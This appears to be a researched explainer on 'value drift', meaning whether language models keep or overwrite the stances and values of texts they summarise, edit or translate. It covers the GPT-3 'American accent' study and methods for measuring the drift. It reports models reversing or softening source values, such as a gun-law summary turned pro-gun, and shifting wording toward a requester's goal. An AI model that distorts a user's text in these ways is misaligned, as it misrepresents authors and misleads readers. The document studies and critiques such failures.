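# Do Language Models Preserve or Overwrite the Values in the Text They Are Given?

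## What does it mean to preserve or overwrite the values in a text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to continue drafts, edit essays, summarise articles and translate speeches. The text a user supplies for such a task, called the source text, often takes a moral or political position, which the model's output may keep, weaken or replace. Value drift is a change in values between the source text and the output. (Some researchers also use the term for changes in a model's own answers during training.) *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes early cases from 2021, when GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, summarised an Australian gun control law as a threat to the right of self-defence.

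An invented letter to a local newspaper shows what can happen:

> Our town should stop fining people for sleeping in the parks. Police issued 212 of these fines last winter, and not one of the people fined could pay. The shelter has forty beds for ninety people. It is cruel to punish someone for having nowhere to go, and the council should repeal the bylaw even if the shops lose some trade.

Here are four summaries that a model might write.

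| What happens to the position | Summary |
|---|---|
| Kept | The writer thinks it cruel to fine people who have nowhere to sleep, and wants the bylaw repealed even at some cost to the shops. |
| Weakened to neutral | Fines for sleeping in the parks raise hard questions about compassion, public space and local business. |
| Partly omitted | The writer wants the council to repeal its fines for sleeping in the parks, because nobody fined last winter could pay. |
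| Reversed | The writer wants the council to keep fining people who sleep in the parks, because the shops would otherwise lose trade. |

A stance is the position a text takes on a particular question: for, against or neutral. The letter is against the town fining people for sleeping in parks. A value is a view, stated or implied, about what is good, right or important. The letter's main value is that it is wrong to punish people for something they cannot help, and that this matters more than trade. A summary can keep a text's stance without keeping its values. The partly omitted summary has the right stance but leaves out the cruelty, so a reader could think the writer was worried about bad debts. A researcher who labelled only stances would count that summary as a success.

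A text can also imply values without stating them. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Australian phrase "tall poppies", which implies suspicion of people who show off their success. They contrast it with the American saying "the squeaky wheel gets the grease", which approves of speaking up for oneself. A summary that replaces such a phrase with a plain one loses the implied value.

### Accurate facts, different framing

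Framing is the choice of words and emphasis that suggests how a matter should be judged. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) quotes a well-known definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which a writer frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them stand out, in order to promote a moral evaluation, among other things. Some scholars reserve the term for cases where the facts are identical and only the wording differs (equivalency framing). *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) argues that this is too narrow for journalism, where writers also choose which facts to stress (emphasis framing). Both kinds matter here because a model that summarises a text chooses both facts and words.

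A fifth summary of the letter might read, "Rough sleepers ran up 212 fines in the town's parks last winter and paid none of them. Repealing the bylaw could cost the shops trade. The shelter has forty beds for ninety people." Every statement in it comes from the letter, but it would leave most readers with less sympathy for the people in the parks.

The trick uses all three devices that Liu (2026) studied in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*: loaded words ("ran up"), a change in who appears to act (the rough sleepers instead of the police), and the order of the information. Liu had one model use these devices to produce 540 reframed versions of 60 news articles while keeping the facts fixed. Three other models (Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6) then had to identify the framing and write a version with as little of it as possible. Their rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for keeping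 the facts, but undid only 4 to 7% of the framing edits. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, since a model cannot recover the original order of an article it has never seen. But the models also reversed only 4 to 8% of the loaded words, which are visible in the text.

Real summaries can also differ in framing without contradicting the facts. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two one-sentence summaries of a BBC article about meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reports a study's finding that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. The machine-written one describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both can be accurate, so a check for factual errors would probably pass both.

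### Carrying a view is different from holding it

Much research on the values of language models asks the models for opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked several models 550 questions, including whether to "close the gates and stop immigration", and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Such a test has no source text, so it measures what a model writes when nobody has supplied a view, not how faithful the model is to an author.

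A model's answers to direct questions do not show how it would summarise the letter. A model that replies neutrally when asked about park fines might still summarise the letter well, as a reporter with no opinion on the matter could. A model that opposes the fines whenever anyone asks is harder to assess, because its summary could oppose them either because the letter does or because the model usually does. Researchers would need to see how it summarises a second letter, in favour of the fines, to tell which.

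AUSIT's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012), which binds members of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, makes them responsible for conveying a message completely and accurately, but not for its content. They may not soften or strengthen the message, or offer an opinion on the job even if asked. Translators who doubt that they can stay impartial should turn the work down or offer to withdraw. A translator can therefore convey the views in a speech without agreeing with them, and a model can preserve the values of a text in the same sense.

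### What each task permits

A faithful output looks different in each task, so the same change can be a fault in one and ordinary work in another.

- Translating changes every word and should change nothing else. The AUSIT standard rules out additions and omissions in content or intent.
- Summarising has to drop material. A summary of the park letter may leave out the number of fines, and perhaps the shops, but a summary that leaves out the moral objection has lost the point of the letter.
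- Editing depends on the request. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, use almost exactly this case: a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want substantive edits to the content.
- Continuation is the loosest. The model has to add new material, and a story or a debate can quite properly bring in a second voice. If the source text is the first half of a letter by one person, though, a sudden change of mind in the second half needs some explanation.

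OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. It lists translating, paraphrasing, summarising and correcting grammar, but not continuation, as transformations of a user's own text, in which the model should output only material drawn from that text. The rule is meant more to let models handle sensitive content that a user already has than to guarantee fidelity, but a model that followed it would have little room to add its own values.

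### Base models, instruction tuning and priors

A base model is trained only to predict text. During training, it assigns probabilities to the next word in passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After enough repetitions the model can write fluently, but it hasn't been trained to do what a user asks. If a user gives it the park letter followed by "TL;DR", it will produce something that plausibly follows such a text on the web, which may be a summary or an angry reply. The 2021 version of GPT-3 was close to a base model.

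Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model follow requests, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with a judgement about which is better, to make answers like the better one more likely.

A model's prior is what it tends to write on a subject when given no source text. One could estimate it by asking the model for a hundred letters about fines for sleeping in parks and counting how many take each stance. A base model's prior comes from its training data, while a tuned model's also comes from the tuning and so need not match the majority stance in its training data.

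### The majority-prior hypothesis and its rivals

Johnson and colleagues started from the idea that a model trained mostly on text from one culture will reflect that culture's mainstream values in its outputs. Over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, and they argue that much of it was American. They chose source texts that diverged from mainstream American values because they expected GPT-3 to have trouble preserving the values in those texts. Under this majority-prior hypothesis, outputs move toward the positions most common in the training data, and they move furthest when the source text is far from those positions.

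A simple formula captures both parts. Put positions on a scale from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). Let *x* be the position of the source text, *m* the most common position in the training data, and *w* the weight of the prior, between 0 and 1. If the output's position *y* is a weighted average, then

*y* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*, so the change is *y* − *x* = *w*(*m* − *x*).

Suppose that *m* is +0.4, meaning that most writing on the subject mildly favours the fines, and that *w* is 0.25. A letter at −0.8 moves by 0.3, to −0.5, while a letter at +0.4 does not move. If the pull were toward neutrality instead, *m* would be 0, and the letter at +0.4 would move to +0.3. Real models will not be this tidy, but the second letter is the important one because it helps distinguish the two explanations. An experiment that uses only minority views will have trouble separating them unless the outputs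 go past neutral.

The hypothesis has at least four rivals. The table shows what each predicts for two letters, one expressing the majority view and one the minority view.

| Explanation | Majority-view letter | Minority-view letter | What should reduce the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority prior | Hardly changes | Moves toward the majority | A source text nearer the majority |
| The request invites it | Changes as the request suggests | Changes as the request suggests | A narrower request |
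| Instruction tuning teaches neutrality or politeness | Softens | Softens | Using the base model |
| Shortening drops material | Loses reasons and detail | Loses about as much | Allowing a longer output |
| The measurement errs | Seems to change | Seems to change | Better labels |

A request can change how a model frames the facts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a summary either neutrally or on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as signing up more customers. GPT-5.4 included the same balance of facts with a goal in the prompt as without one, but its wording shifted toward the goal by about 0.2, on a scale where each fact scores −1, 0 or 1. A typical change was to describe a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Ordinary requests, such as "make this sound more professional",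 contain weaker hints of the same kind. The request cannot explain every change, however, because Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found significant changes of meaning even when they asked models for grammar edits only.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to be neutral. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written task examples, it rose by 0.01. This experiment measured the opinions the model expressed, not how it treated a source text, but the results fit Abdulhai and colleagues' user study, in which heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The fine-tuning results would also fit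 the majority-prior hypothesis if the common view happened to be close to neutral.

Agreement between models doesn't settle the question either. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all shifted 300 personal narratives in the same direction on all 13 measures of style, for example by using fewer contractions and less first person. Similar training data or similar tuning could explain this.

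In *CLEAR* (2025), models asked only to improve an argument, not summarize it, still shortened it by about 5 to 37% on average. Cuts can make a strong text bland, and in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. If most of the reviews were positive, though, most changes would start from positive anyway. Cutting alone is a poor explanation for a reversal like the one in the fourth summary of the letter.

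Measurement error is easy to underestimate. Pastorino and Moosavi had three models vote on whether each summary was framed, then had experts check 320 of the labels. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the models had labelled unframed. Most of the models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias* changed the framing in 14.5 to 16% of cases, so labelling errors this common could hide a real effect or produce a false one. Noise can also produce apparent support for the second half of the majority-prior hypothesis. A text that gets an extreme score partly by luck will tend to score closer to the middle the next time, so researchers who choose source texts for their extreme scores should expect some apparent drift even if the model preserves every view.

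## What did the first study of GPT-3 find?

The majority-prior hypothesis comes from a small study that seven researchers ran in 2021, when few academics could use GPT-3. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) released the first results in a preprint, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*. Johnson (2026) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, that the preprint had more than 240 citations by March 2026. The thesis also describes how Johnson completely rewrote the preprint as a journal article, going back over the raw data and taking comments from the original co-authors. The article came out in *AI and Ethics* in March 2026. The two versions differ in places, including once on whether a text's values changed at all.

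### How the study worked

In early trials, the team noticed that GPT-3's summaries sometimes changed the values of a text. To investigate, team members picked texts from countries where they had lived, in languages they spoke, covering ten countries and six languages in all. They wanted well-known texts with clear values, so they mostly chose laws, political speeches and philosophy.

The team gave the texts to Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, using two summarising templates from OpenAI. One puts "tl;dr:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the text. OpenAI wrote the other to get an explanation that a second grader (about seven years old) could follow. The team ran each English text six times, three with each template. They usually ran texts in other languages ten to twelve times, and some of those runs used the team's own English translations. To save money, they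 capped outputs at 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a little under 200 English words. The whole team then read the outputs together, set aside the incoherent ones and discussed whether the values had changed.

The team used the World Values Survey to gauge national opinion. The survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, politics and social norms. Its seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). When the values in an output differed from those in its source text, the team checked whether the new values resembled the answers of American respondents.

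### What happened to the texts

The table covers the six texts for which Johnson and colleagues give the most detail in the 2026 article.

| Source text | Value in the source | Value in a changed output | Runs that kept the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, 1996 | Owning a gun is a privilege that depends on public safety | The right to armed self-defence is under threat | 4 of 6 |
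| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Men's wish to dominate women deserves criticism | Women are naturally drawn to dangerous men | 3 of 9 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | Stable, wealthy countries have a moral duty to take in refugees | Immigration should be limited | 6 of 20 |
| French report on secularism, 2003 | Secularism unites the nation and protects individual freedom | Muslims are a threat to France | 1 of 12 |
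| UN convention on discrimination against women | Women and men have equal rights to decide how many children to have | The UN's opinions about women are all bad | 7 of 8 |
| UNESCO draft on the ethics of AI | People who build and use AI must limit its environmental damage | None reported | All, by the authors' reading |

The reversed summary of the firearms law was right about much of the law, including its ban on self-loading rifles in most circumstances and its requirement that owners prove a "genuine reason" for having a gun. But GPT-3 also wrote that this was the first step toward confiscating every firearm, and included a call for Australians to have their representatives vote against "this bill", although it had already been law for 25 years. In four of the other five runs, GPT-3 kept the value reasonably well. In the fifth, it put the blame on the Greens party.

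De Beauvoir's excerpt ironically describes the average Western man's ideal woman as one who argues back but finally gives in. One GPT-3 output turned it into dating advice in which nice men are boring. In another, men want an equal and women want a superior. A third copied the French passage and added the comment "Ce texte est un appel au viol" (this text is a call to rape).

Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, was defending the decision to admit over a million refugees. The excerpt dwells on what refugees endure and says that Germany's principles for dealing with them come from its constitution. One output was simply a list of three statements in favour of limiting immigration, for humanitarian reasons among others. Another recommended treating refugees well partly so that they would not become dangerous. (The article's counts for this text, 6 faithful, 10 changed and 5 nonsensical or irrelevant,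 add up to 21 rather than 20.)

The smaller tests had similar results. Given a Spanish minister's speech that called feminists and LGBTI people allies, GPT-3 generated the claim that LGBTI demands are not feminist. Its output for a Lithuanian president's speech about Soviet deportations contained many historical errors, though the model also handled the language poorly.

### The authors' explanation

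Johnson and colleagues attribute these changes to the training data, which was 93% English, 1.8% French and 1.5% German. They use "American accent" to mean a tendency to favour autonomy, individual rights and markets even when the source text does not. They suggest that the Merkel outputs reflect the first Trump administration's rhetoric about refugees, which was recent when OpenAI trained the model.

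The paper's opinion data support this only loosely. In a 2019 poll it cites, 47% of Americans thought protecting gun rights was more important than controlling gun ownership, with 81% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats holding that view. The reversed summary matches one side of a nearly even split, so it is odd evidence for a pull toward the majority. In the World Values Survey, 69.5% of Americans preferred freedom to security, but so did 51.2% of Australians. On immigration, the paper compares the 32% of Americans who said that it increases unemployment with the 49.9% of Germans who disagreed, which leaves out how many Germans agreed.

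The "call to rape" comment fits even less well. The paper connects it with a poll in which 25% of Americans, but only 8% of French people, agreed that women often make up or exaggerate claims of abuse or rape. Someone who denounces a passage as a call to rape is not downplaying rape.

The UN text fits the majority-prior hypothesis poorly, as the authors acknowledge. They note that 61.8% of American answers on abortion fell in the disapproving half of the scale, and that the United States is one of six UN members that have not ratified the convention. If the hypothesis were right, GPT-3 should have shifted the text's values, but it did not. The authors suggest that negotiation among many countries gives a text values from many cultures, so that no single view dominates, or that consensus language about rights leaves less to reinterpret.

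A simpler explanation is that the UN excerpt explicitly states its position as a rule, while de Beauvoir never says in hers that she disapproves of what she describes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require plainly worded texts by single authors who hold minority views. The abortion figures may also be the wrong comparison, since the UN excerpt is about the number and spacing of children and never mentions abortion.

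### Describing values instead of scoring them

In 2021 most tests of language models scored outputs against a fixed standard, such as an answer key or a measure of toxicity. The paper argues that such standards reflect the culture of the people who write them. It favors starting from moral value pluralism, the view that several values can be legitimate even where they conflict, and that no single ranking settles every case. Pluralists can still think some values are better reasoned or better suited to a situation, so they are not relativists. Researchers who take this approach examine whose values dominate a model's outputs and whose are missing, without deciding whose ought to dominate.

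Johnson and colleagues suggest making this more systematic by labelling the values in both the source text and the output, using a list of six types. Five come from the philosopher Thomas Nagel: obligations, rights, utility, perfectionist ends and private commitments. They add a sixth for shared global responsibilities, such as protecting the environment. Under this scheme, the firearms reversal would presumably be a move from utility to rights, but they did not label their own results this way.

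The descriptive approach works well for summaries because the source text supplies the standard. A reader can see that the output reversed Australia's gun law without deciding whether the law is a good one. The World Values Survey fits this approach less naturally. It records what representative samples of people tell interviewers, while a base model's prior comes from what a far less representative set of people wrote, mostly online. The survey could therefore describe American opinion accurately but American web pages poorly.

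### How much can one reversal in six show?

The study anticipates the complaint that its examples were cherry-picked. It describes its method as "beachcombing", or collecting revealing outputs from among many random ones. It argues that rare outputs matter because a fault that appears in one run out of six will occur very often when millions of people use a model.

This is a fair defence of the limited claim that GPT-3, given a standard summarising prompt, sometimes produced text with the opposite values to its source. One example among the printed outputs is enough to show that. But the argument from scale depends on how often this happens, and six runs give only a very rough estimate. If the runs are independent, one reversal in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 64% (95% confidence interval).

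The selection of texts makes an overall rate even harder to estimate. Apart from the UN and UNESCO texts, the article's appendix lists those whose values changed in at least one of six English runs or one of three in another language. If GPT-3 reversed a text's values only 5% of the time, the chance of at least one reversal in six runs would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, so a team that tried enough texts would find several to list. The team also did not always fix the number of runs in advance. It ran the Merkel text 20 times because the outputs kept changing. OpenAI was also updating the model during the tests, and the team noticed a clear improvement in July 2021.

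Some of the counts are too lopsided for such worries to explain. If eleven of twelve outputs really lost the values of the secularism text, GPT-3 was handling that text badly. But the counts depend on the coding, and the people who coded the outputs had chosen the texts because they expected trouble. Neither version of the study describes blind coding, in which readers label outputs without knowing the hypothesis, or reports how often the coders agreed before they talked.

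This appears to have mattered. In the preprint, the UN convention is among the texts that changed, with outputs leaning toward "pro-life" opinions. In the 2026 article, it is one of the two most stable texts, and the printed outputs include "The right to an abortion is a human right". The second look at the raw data may have corrected a mistake, but one that large in the first reading would be a reason to want independent coders.

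The standard also seems to vary between texts. The UNESCO excerpt is entirely about the damage AI causes, but five of the seven outputs in the article credit AI with helping the environment. The article still counts this text as stable. It is stricter with the Merkel excerpt, which it labels as saying that financially stable countries have a duty to take in refugees. The passage it reproduces does not mention money and stops just before listing any principles, so a model could stay close to those words and still fail to match the label.

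### Was GPT-3 summarising at all?

Neither template contained a request to summarise. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's description of the first, which presents "tl;dr:" as a way to get a task done "with no instructions". As with the park letter, a base model may follow "tl;dr:" with a summary or an angry reply.

*GPT Demo Set List*, an account by someone who demonstrated GPT-3 for OpenAI in its early days, gives the wording of the second template. The template begins with a parent saying that their second grader asked what a passage means. After the passage, the parent says "I rephrased it for him" in plain language, and the model continues from there. A plausible continuation is the rephrased passage, perhaps followed by more of the parent's story.

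One of the Merkel outputs looks like this. It opens by describing what refugees go through and concludes that "we" should help them, which is faithful enough. After a closing quotation mark, a narrator explains "to him" that Germany cannot take in everyone. The output reads more naturally as a fairly good summary for a child followed by an invented parent's opinion, though the paper treats it as one summary that shifts from sympathy to gatekeeping. The "call to rape" remark also follows a closing quotation mark. In the Spanish output, a commentator wonders whether they have explained themselves well, and one of the UNESCO outputs breaks off to declare a love of plain language.

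Davinci had trouble even when the request was explicit. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked the base model to summarise news articles in three sentences and paid people to judge the results. The base model averaged 0.76 out of 1 for faithfulness, against 0.99 for a version tuned to follow instructions. Its summaries of ordinary news thus failed about a quarter of the time, and a clash of cultures could not explain the failures. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, the base model's score also rose to 0.99. On a second set of articles, where the example summaries were poor, its score fell. A few examples could hardly have changed the model's prior about politics, so much of the unfaithfulness probably came from failing to understand the task.

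A reasonable reply is that even if GPT-3 was imitating a comment, the comment still reflects the training data and would still mislead a user who wanted a summary. But the result would then show which remarks tend to follow a gun law on the web, and people who comment on gun laws are not a representative sample of any country. It would also be weak evidence about models that do attempt the summary, as the tuned models in later studies generally do.

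### American, English-language or common online?

The phrase "American accent" combines three claims that may not all be true: that the outputs leaned toward American values, toward values common in English-language text, and toward whatever people often post online about a subject. The 93% figure is for text in English, which Australians, Indians and Britons also write, and the paper gives no figure for the American share.

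The firearms output sounds American in its fear of confiscation, but it addresses Australian citizens, and Australia has gun owners who oppose its laws. The run that blamed the Greens also suggests an Australian perspective, since the Greens matter far more in Australian politics than in American. The secularism outputs differ by language. The English example in the appendix calls the French government undemocratic for restricting religious symbols, which is roughly the predicted American criticism. The French example warns that Muslims want to take away France's values, a view with many supporters in France. Two examples prove little, but they are what one would expect if the model drew on whatever was common in each language.

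The preprint includes two American source texts, which could have served as controls. GPT-3 kept the values of a speech by Tarana Burke, who founded the #MeToo movement. It lost those of Malcolm X's "The Ballot or the Bullet", which attacks both major parties, and repeated that the Democrats are the party of the Ku Klux Klan. Johnson and colleagues say that the shift was "often less pronounced" with American authors, but give no counts. An activist's speech is also a weak control, because its values may be as far from the American majority's as de Beauvoir's are. The missing test is a text that supports the majority view, like the letter supporting the park fines. GPT-3 should have left a mainstream American speech almost unchanged if the majority-prior hypothesis is right, but some outputs should have attacked the speech if GPT-3 was imitating comments.

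Later surveys of models suggest that "American" is too narrow a label. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten survey questions to five GPT models and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries in general. GPT-4o's answers were closest to those from Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, and GPT-3.5-turbo's to those from Sweden, Norway and Denmark.

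In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) found that five of eight models were closest to the United States, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But they compared only six countries, and the other five were China, France, India, Iran and Japan, so a model with values common across English-speaking countries would have looked American. On one question in Johnson's later benchmark, in the thesis, about having homosexual neighbours, Google's PaLM model gave answers closest to those of Russia and Vietnam. All three studies measured answers to survey questions, which may not predict how a model treats someone else's text.

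Nobody can now run the missing controls on the original model, because OpenAI shut Davinci down on 4 January 2024. The company plans to shut down its replacement, davinci-002, on 28 September 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Researchers can still try the same texts on other base models. They could also ask Johnson for the unpublished outputs, which the article offers on request, and have people who don't know the hypothesis label them.

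## How is a change in values detected?

The GPT-3 team read outputs together and discussed them, which is manageable for a few dozen texts. Later studies compare thousands, so they need methods that are quicker and easier for others to repeat. Nearly all of these methods reduce each text to something easier to compare, such as a label, a count of certain words or a list of numbers. If this reduction leaves out a value, the method can't detect a change in it.

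### Stance labels

The most direct method is to label the stance of the source text and of the output separately, then check whether the labels match. The researcher first has to specify what the stance is about, since the park letter is against the fines but for repealing the bylaw. The researcher then chooses the labels (often "for", "against" and "neutral") and writes instructions for doubtful cases. The labeller can be a person, a classifier (a program trained on texts labelled by people) or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to label or score texts).

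The number of stance labels greatly affects how much change a study detects. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) gave a model one of 112 debate topics and a stance on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. A second call to the same model then tried to identify the stance from the argument alone. There was no source text, so the experiment tests whether a model can express and read a stance, not whether it is faithful to a writer. GPT-5.4 recovered the original stance 59% of the time, and none of the nine models scored above 70%. But most of GPT-5.4's errors changed "agree" to "agree strongly", or "disagree" to "disagree strongly". Merging the two degrees on each side would raise its score to 92%, so a study with three labels would have missed that mild opinions were turning into strong ones.

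A stance label also ignores reasons, as the partly omitted summary of the park letter showed.

### Transition tables

A stance transition table groups texts by their stance before and after a model processes them. Suppose a model summarises 100 political texts, of which 40 lean left, 20 are neutral and 40 lean right.

| Source text | Output left | Output neutral | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
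| Left | 32 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Neutral | 4 | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| Right | 6 | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 21 | 100 |

The preservation rate is the share of outputs that keep the stance of their source text. These outputs lie on the diagonal, so the rate is (32 + 15 + 20) / 100 = 67%. It is 32/40 = 80% for left texts and 20/40 = 50% for right texts. The column sums give the output totals, which are 32 + 4 + 6 = 42 left, 8 + 15 + 14 = 37 neutral and 0 + 1 + 20 = 21 right. Six texts reversed stance, all from right to left.

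The 67% rate shows none of this. Swapping left and right throughout the table would leave the rate at 67%, but the model would then favour the right. Scoring left as −1, neutral as 0 and right as +1 gives the direction of drift. The source texts average 0 and the outputs average (21 − 42) / 100 = −0.21, so the drift is to the left. The average doesn't show how many texts switched sides and how many only became neutral. Of the 20 right texts that changed, 14 became neutral, as did all 8 of the left texts that changed. A pull toward neutrality would explain those 22 changes, but not the six right texts that became left.

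Totals can also mislead, because opposite changes cancel out. The number of left texts only rises from 40 to 42, although eight texts moved out of that group and ten moved in. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a real case of this when three small open models labelled tweets. One of them, Zephyr, put the share of hate speech at exactly the correct figure, 43.0%, even though it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

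Finally, the preservation rate depends on the mix of texts, because it is an average of the rates for left, neutral and right texts (80%, 75% and 50%), weighted by the number of each. With 70 left texts, 20 neutral and 10 right, the same model would score 76%. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every starting stance equal weight.

### How well do LLM judges agree with people?

A transition table is only as good as its labels. The usual check is to have people label a sample of the same texts independently. Raw agreement looks impressive when one label is very common, so many studies report Cohen's kappa instead:

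κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people labelled the stance of 150 samples of news about the war in Ukraine and agreed on 86% of them. They would have agreed on about 39% by chance, so kappa was 0.77. Kappa between each person and the language model phi-4 was lower, at 0.62 and 0.58.

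The reliability of detection is limited to a fairly low level by how often human labellers agree with each other. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), two researchers labelled models' political answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and their labels matched with a kappa of 0.68.

A group of LLM judges can match people about as well as people match each other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the median score of three LLM judges with the median of three human annotators on 200 responses. The correlation was 0.85 (1 would be perfect), while pairs of humans averaged 0.77. However, the judges and the humans put only 80.5% of the responses on the same side of neutral. That figure matters more for a transition table, because a small disagreement near the middle of the scale moves a text into a different column.

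Other studies found less agreement between judges and people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between judges and people who placed 100 responses on a scale from left to right. This test was deliberately hard, because the responses came from the condition on which the judges agreed least with each other. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), human checkers accepted a judge's label for 31 of 35 direct responses to politicians' statements and 28 of 35 quote posts. They could see the label while deciding, which probably made them more lenient than people who had to choose their own.

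Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. The stance scores of two judges in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) correlated at 0.923 overall but at only 0.400 on gun control. Judges can also agree because they share a habit. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged everyday acts and picked the moral principles behind each judgement. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict about 88% of the time across five kinds of moral question. The principles picked to explain why an act was wrong had an average overlap of 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of the strongest models. Three model judges may therefore provide less evidence than three independent opinions would. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tries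 to reduce this risk by taking a majority vote among models from China, the EU and the US.

When a model is used to label values, the most worrying bias is one that could be mistaken for value drift. According to the human labels in Kotte's data, 67.5% of a set of tweets opposed abortion. The three models put the figure between 28% and 44%, and used the label for no stance too often. If people label the source texts and one of these models labels the outputs, even perfect copies will seem to drift toward neutral. These were small models, and stronger ones may well do better, but researchers have to check that they do.

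### Word lists

Word lists are much simpler. Software calculates the share of words in the source text and in the output that belong to some category, then compares the two. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links English words to eight emotions, such as fear and trust, and to positive or negative sentiment. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) has over 90 categories, ranging from pronouns to analytical thinking.

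Moral foundations dictionaries cover five categories of moral language: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (sometimes called purity). The second version of the original dictionary lists virtue words and vice words for each. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives "compassion" and "harm" as examples for care, and "obey" and "chaos" for authority. An extended dictionary gives each of its 3,270 words a probability of belonging to each category, based on crowd workers' annotations, along with sentiment scores. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) multiplies a word's probability by the strength of its sentiment, so that words with a clear moral charge rank highest.

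Word lists take few resources to use, and anyone can see which words produced a result. But counting words doesn't show whether a text endorses a value. "It is cruel to punish them" and "It is not cruel to punish them" have the same number of care words. Emotions don't reliably indicate stance either, since letters for and against the fines could be equally angry. Word lists also miss values that a text only implies, as with the phrase "tall poppies". *MFTCXplain* (2025) points out that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interactions, and that the link between a person's use of such language and their moral concerns varies between moral foundations.

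### Moral-foundations classifiers

A trained classifier can take the whole sentence into account. Developers train it to predict the labels people have given to texts, such as the 35,108 tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. The classifier gives a new text a probability for each moral foundation, and researchers treat a foundation as present if its probability is above some threshold. They run the classifier on both the source text and the language model's output to see which foundations have appeared or disappeared.

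A classifier trained on tweets may do badly on laws or speeches. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting a general language model worked better than fine-tuned classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of text, although the classifiers did better on the kinds they were trained on. The prompt mattered a lot. On Reddit comments, asking about all five foundations at once instead of one at a time raised the F1 score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43, which is still low on a scale of 0 to 1. F1 penalises both missed labels and false ones.

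*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) is more optimistic. The study had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label the moral foundations in about 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts that nearly 700 people had annotated. Since the annotators often disagreed, the study estimated the correct labels statistically, giving more weight to annotators who seemed reliable. Judged against these estimates, the models missed 19% of the moral content on average, compared with 53% for people, but saw foundations that weren't there 16% of the time, compared with 10% for people. An independent expert also reviewed a selection of posts where the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models on most of them.

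There are two reasons for caution. First, each model entered the calculation as an extra annotator, so its own labels helped set the standard for judging it. Second, false labels are a serious problem when detecting change. Claude found care in 36% of the tweets that, by the estimate, had none, so care could seem to appear or vanish between two texts that both lack it. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) similarly reports that language models applied the label "moralising" more freely than people did.

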